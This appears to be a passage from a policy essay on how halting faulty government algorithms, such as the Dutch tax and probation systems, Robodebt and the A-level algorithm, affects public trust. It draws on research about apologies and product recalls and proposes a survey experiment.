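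*Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie* (Snel, Engbersen and colleagues, 2023) used five surveys with more than 50,000 respondents in total and found that the share of people who trusted the national government fell from 69% in April 2020 to 29% in September 2021. The starting point was unusually high, because people often support their government at the beginning of a crisis. The decline was closely related to growing discontent with covid policy. The study mentions the childcare scandal only as one of several other concerns and does not measure its effect.

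Private taxpayers' opinion of the tax office fell by about half a point in two years, although most of them had nothing to do with childcare benefits. Tax advisers, who deal with the office frequently, gave it a slightly better grade in 2021 than in 2019, so the service had probably not become much worse. Private taxpayers were more likely reacting to the news or to their general view of the government.

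More recent figures suggest that people can think an agency works better without trusting it more. By 2025, private taxpayers' grade for the tax office had recovered to 6.44, but their score on separate questions about trust was lower than in 2024. Changes to the questions did not fully explain the fall. Fixing software and answering the phone promptly may improve an agency's grade long before they improve trust.

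England's A-level algorithm is even harder to study this way because the government abandoned it four days after pupils received their results. Any change in trust between a survey from before the summer and one from the autumn would reflect the combined effects of the algorithm, the protests, the reversal and the pandemic.

### Apologies and corrections

Experiments on trust between people suggest that the best response to a failure depends on its cause. In 2004, the management researcher Peter Kim and colleagues showed participants a video of a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was that the accountant didn't know the tax rules, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. If evidence of guilt came out later, however, people who had apologised regained more trust than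 those who had denied the accusation.

These results fit some of the cases fairly well. The Dutch probation service could explain OxRec's swapped formulas as a mistake, so an apology and a repair might restore trust. Robodebt also raised doubts about officials' honesty, which switching off the software did not address. But the experiments concerned one accountant, and people may judge a government department differently.

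There is also some evidence that visible correction helps. Longoni and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which people stopped relying on an algorithm after a mistake more readily than on a human adviser, unless the algorithm could learn from its mistakes. Under some conditions, a convincing repair might therefore preserve trust without stopping the system. But the studies concerned advice that people were free to ignore, and a benefit applicant cannot choose a different algorithm.

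Dutch researchers have looked at what officials could do besides correcting errors. In late 2023 the tax office asked Utrecht University how to strengthen public trust. The university's *Managementsamenvatting bij rapport Vertrekken vanuit vertrouwen* describes interviews with 18 employees and 19 citizens and an analysis of the tax office's surveys. The researchers recommend sincere listening and proper acknowledgement. The advice is sensible, but interviews can only show what people think would help. To find out whether acknowledgement works, the tax office could send two versions of a letter to randomly chosen groups and compare their trust afterwards.

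### What product recalls suggest

A product recall resembles halting an AI system in that a company admits a fault and takes something out of use. In experiments published in 1994, the marketing researchers George Siomkos and Gary Kurzbard compared ways a company might respond to a dangerous product. People saw less danger and were more willing to buy from the company again when it recalled the product voluntarily or did more than the law required. They reacted worse when it denied the problem or waited until it was ordered to act.

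Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu (2009) studied 153 recalls of consumer products in the US and found that share prices fell further when companies had acted proactively than when they had been slow to respond. Their explanation was that investors took a prompt recall as a sign that the fault would be very expensive. If an agency voluntarily halts an AI system, people may similarly suspect that it has found other problems.

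The best-known case of a recall restoring trust is Johnson & Johnson's recall of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, after someone put cyanide in capsules and killed seven people in the Chicago area. The company lost most of its market share but regained much of it within about a year, after introducing tamper-resistant packaging. Customers could see the new packaging for themselves, and a criminal outside the company had caused the deaths. An agency that wrote its own faulty formula lacks these advantages, because the public can't see the fix as easily and the agency itself made the error.

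Product recalls usually include a refund or replacement. Johnson and colleagues found that most operators that abandoned a system offered nothing comparable. Halting a system without redress is more like taking a dangerous heater off the shelves without contacting the people who already own one.

Voluntary and forced action are also harder to tell apart for public systems. The probation service itself paused OxRec, but only on the day the inspectors published their report. Some people would see this as a responsible decision, and others as one it could no longer avoid.

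### Testing the effect of a halt

The experiments by Longoni and colleagues did not vary whether the government stopped the failed system, so they cannot show how a suspension affects trust. The experiments by Manoli and colleagues did not test this either. The evidence from apologies and recalls is indirect, because it concerns people and products the public can usually avoid.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to five groups and give four of them different versions of a story about a faulty benefits model. In the first version the agency keeps using the model, in the second it stops using it voluntarily, in the third a regulator forces it to stop, and in the fourth the agency stops using the model and reviews past decisions. The fifth group would read nothing about the fault. The researchers could then measure trust in that agency and in others,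 and ask again a few months later.

A survey experiment with five groups would need about 400 people in each, or 2,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between two groups (d = 0.2). Paying participants 35 cents each would cost $700. Real behaviour would be better evidence than survey answers. An agency could, for example, count benefit applications before and after a halt and compare them with the counts in similar regions where nothing had changed.

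### Two predictions, and how to announce a halt

One prediction is that stopping a deficient system raises trust because people see that oversight works. This prediction fits the strong support for regulators' powers and the better reactions to voluntary recalls. If it is right, agencies should announce halts prominently and name whoever found the fault.

A halt could instead lower trust by publicising the fault, and the distrust could spread to other systems. The experiments on how people generalise from failures support this, as does the low public awareness of benefit algorithms. An agency worried that distrust will spread would explain exactly which system failed and what checks it has made elsewhere.

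Both predictions could be right about different people. In an invented example, a halt raises trust by six points on a 100-point scale among people who already knew about the fault, and lowers it by four points among those who didn't. If 18% already knew, average trust would fall by about 2.2 points. If 60% already knew because of a scandal, it would rise by 2 points. With these figures, the halt raises average trust only if more than 40% of people already knew.

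An agency that wanted only to maximise trust would therefore announce the end of notorious systems and drop the others quietly. People whose cases had been decided by the systems dropped quietly would not know to ask for a review. The agency would also be taking a risk. If journalists find the fault later, people will also learn that the agency hid it, and an apology is less convincing after the evidence is public.

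An announcement could tell people how to have their cases reviewed and also limit unjustified suspicion of other systems. The results on contractors and human oversight suggest that the agency could limit this suspicion by naming other systems that share the same vendor, data or code, saying which ones an auditor has checked, and explaining how officials review the output of those still in use.

Assurances of human oversight have to be true. In Longoni and colleagues' experiment, a sentence about human oversight was enough to calm people, even though they couldn't check it. Spanish police officers almost always keep VioGén's rating, so telling the public that an officer always decides would reassure people more than the facts justify. An agency that says its staff are in charge should also publish how often they overrule the software.

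### When lower trust is an improvement

As O'Neill argues, trust is useful to people only if the institution deserves it, and the Dutch figures show that people can trust an institution that doesn't. In 2019, benefit recipients gave the benefits office its highest grade since at least 2010, although it had been wrongly pursuing parents for years. The grade fell after the full story came out and the government promised compensation. By then recipients trusted the office less but had a more accurate picture of how it had behaved.

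In *Beyond the bubble that is Robodebt*, Braithwaite argued that the Australian government was attacking its own integrity by persisting with the Robodebt scheme. On this view, officials did the damage when they ignored the warnings, and the later publicity only revealed it. The next opinion poll would therefore have been a poor way to judge the decision to halt the scheme.

Unjustified distrust is harmful too. A disabled person who doesn't apply for a benefit because another state's algorithm failed may lose money that a sound system would have paid. Measures of average trust combine this person's distrust with that of people who have good reason to be wary. Researchers would learn more by comparing agencies to see whether people come to trust those with well-tested systems more than those that have never checked theirs.
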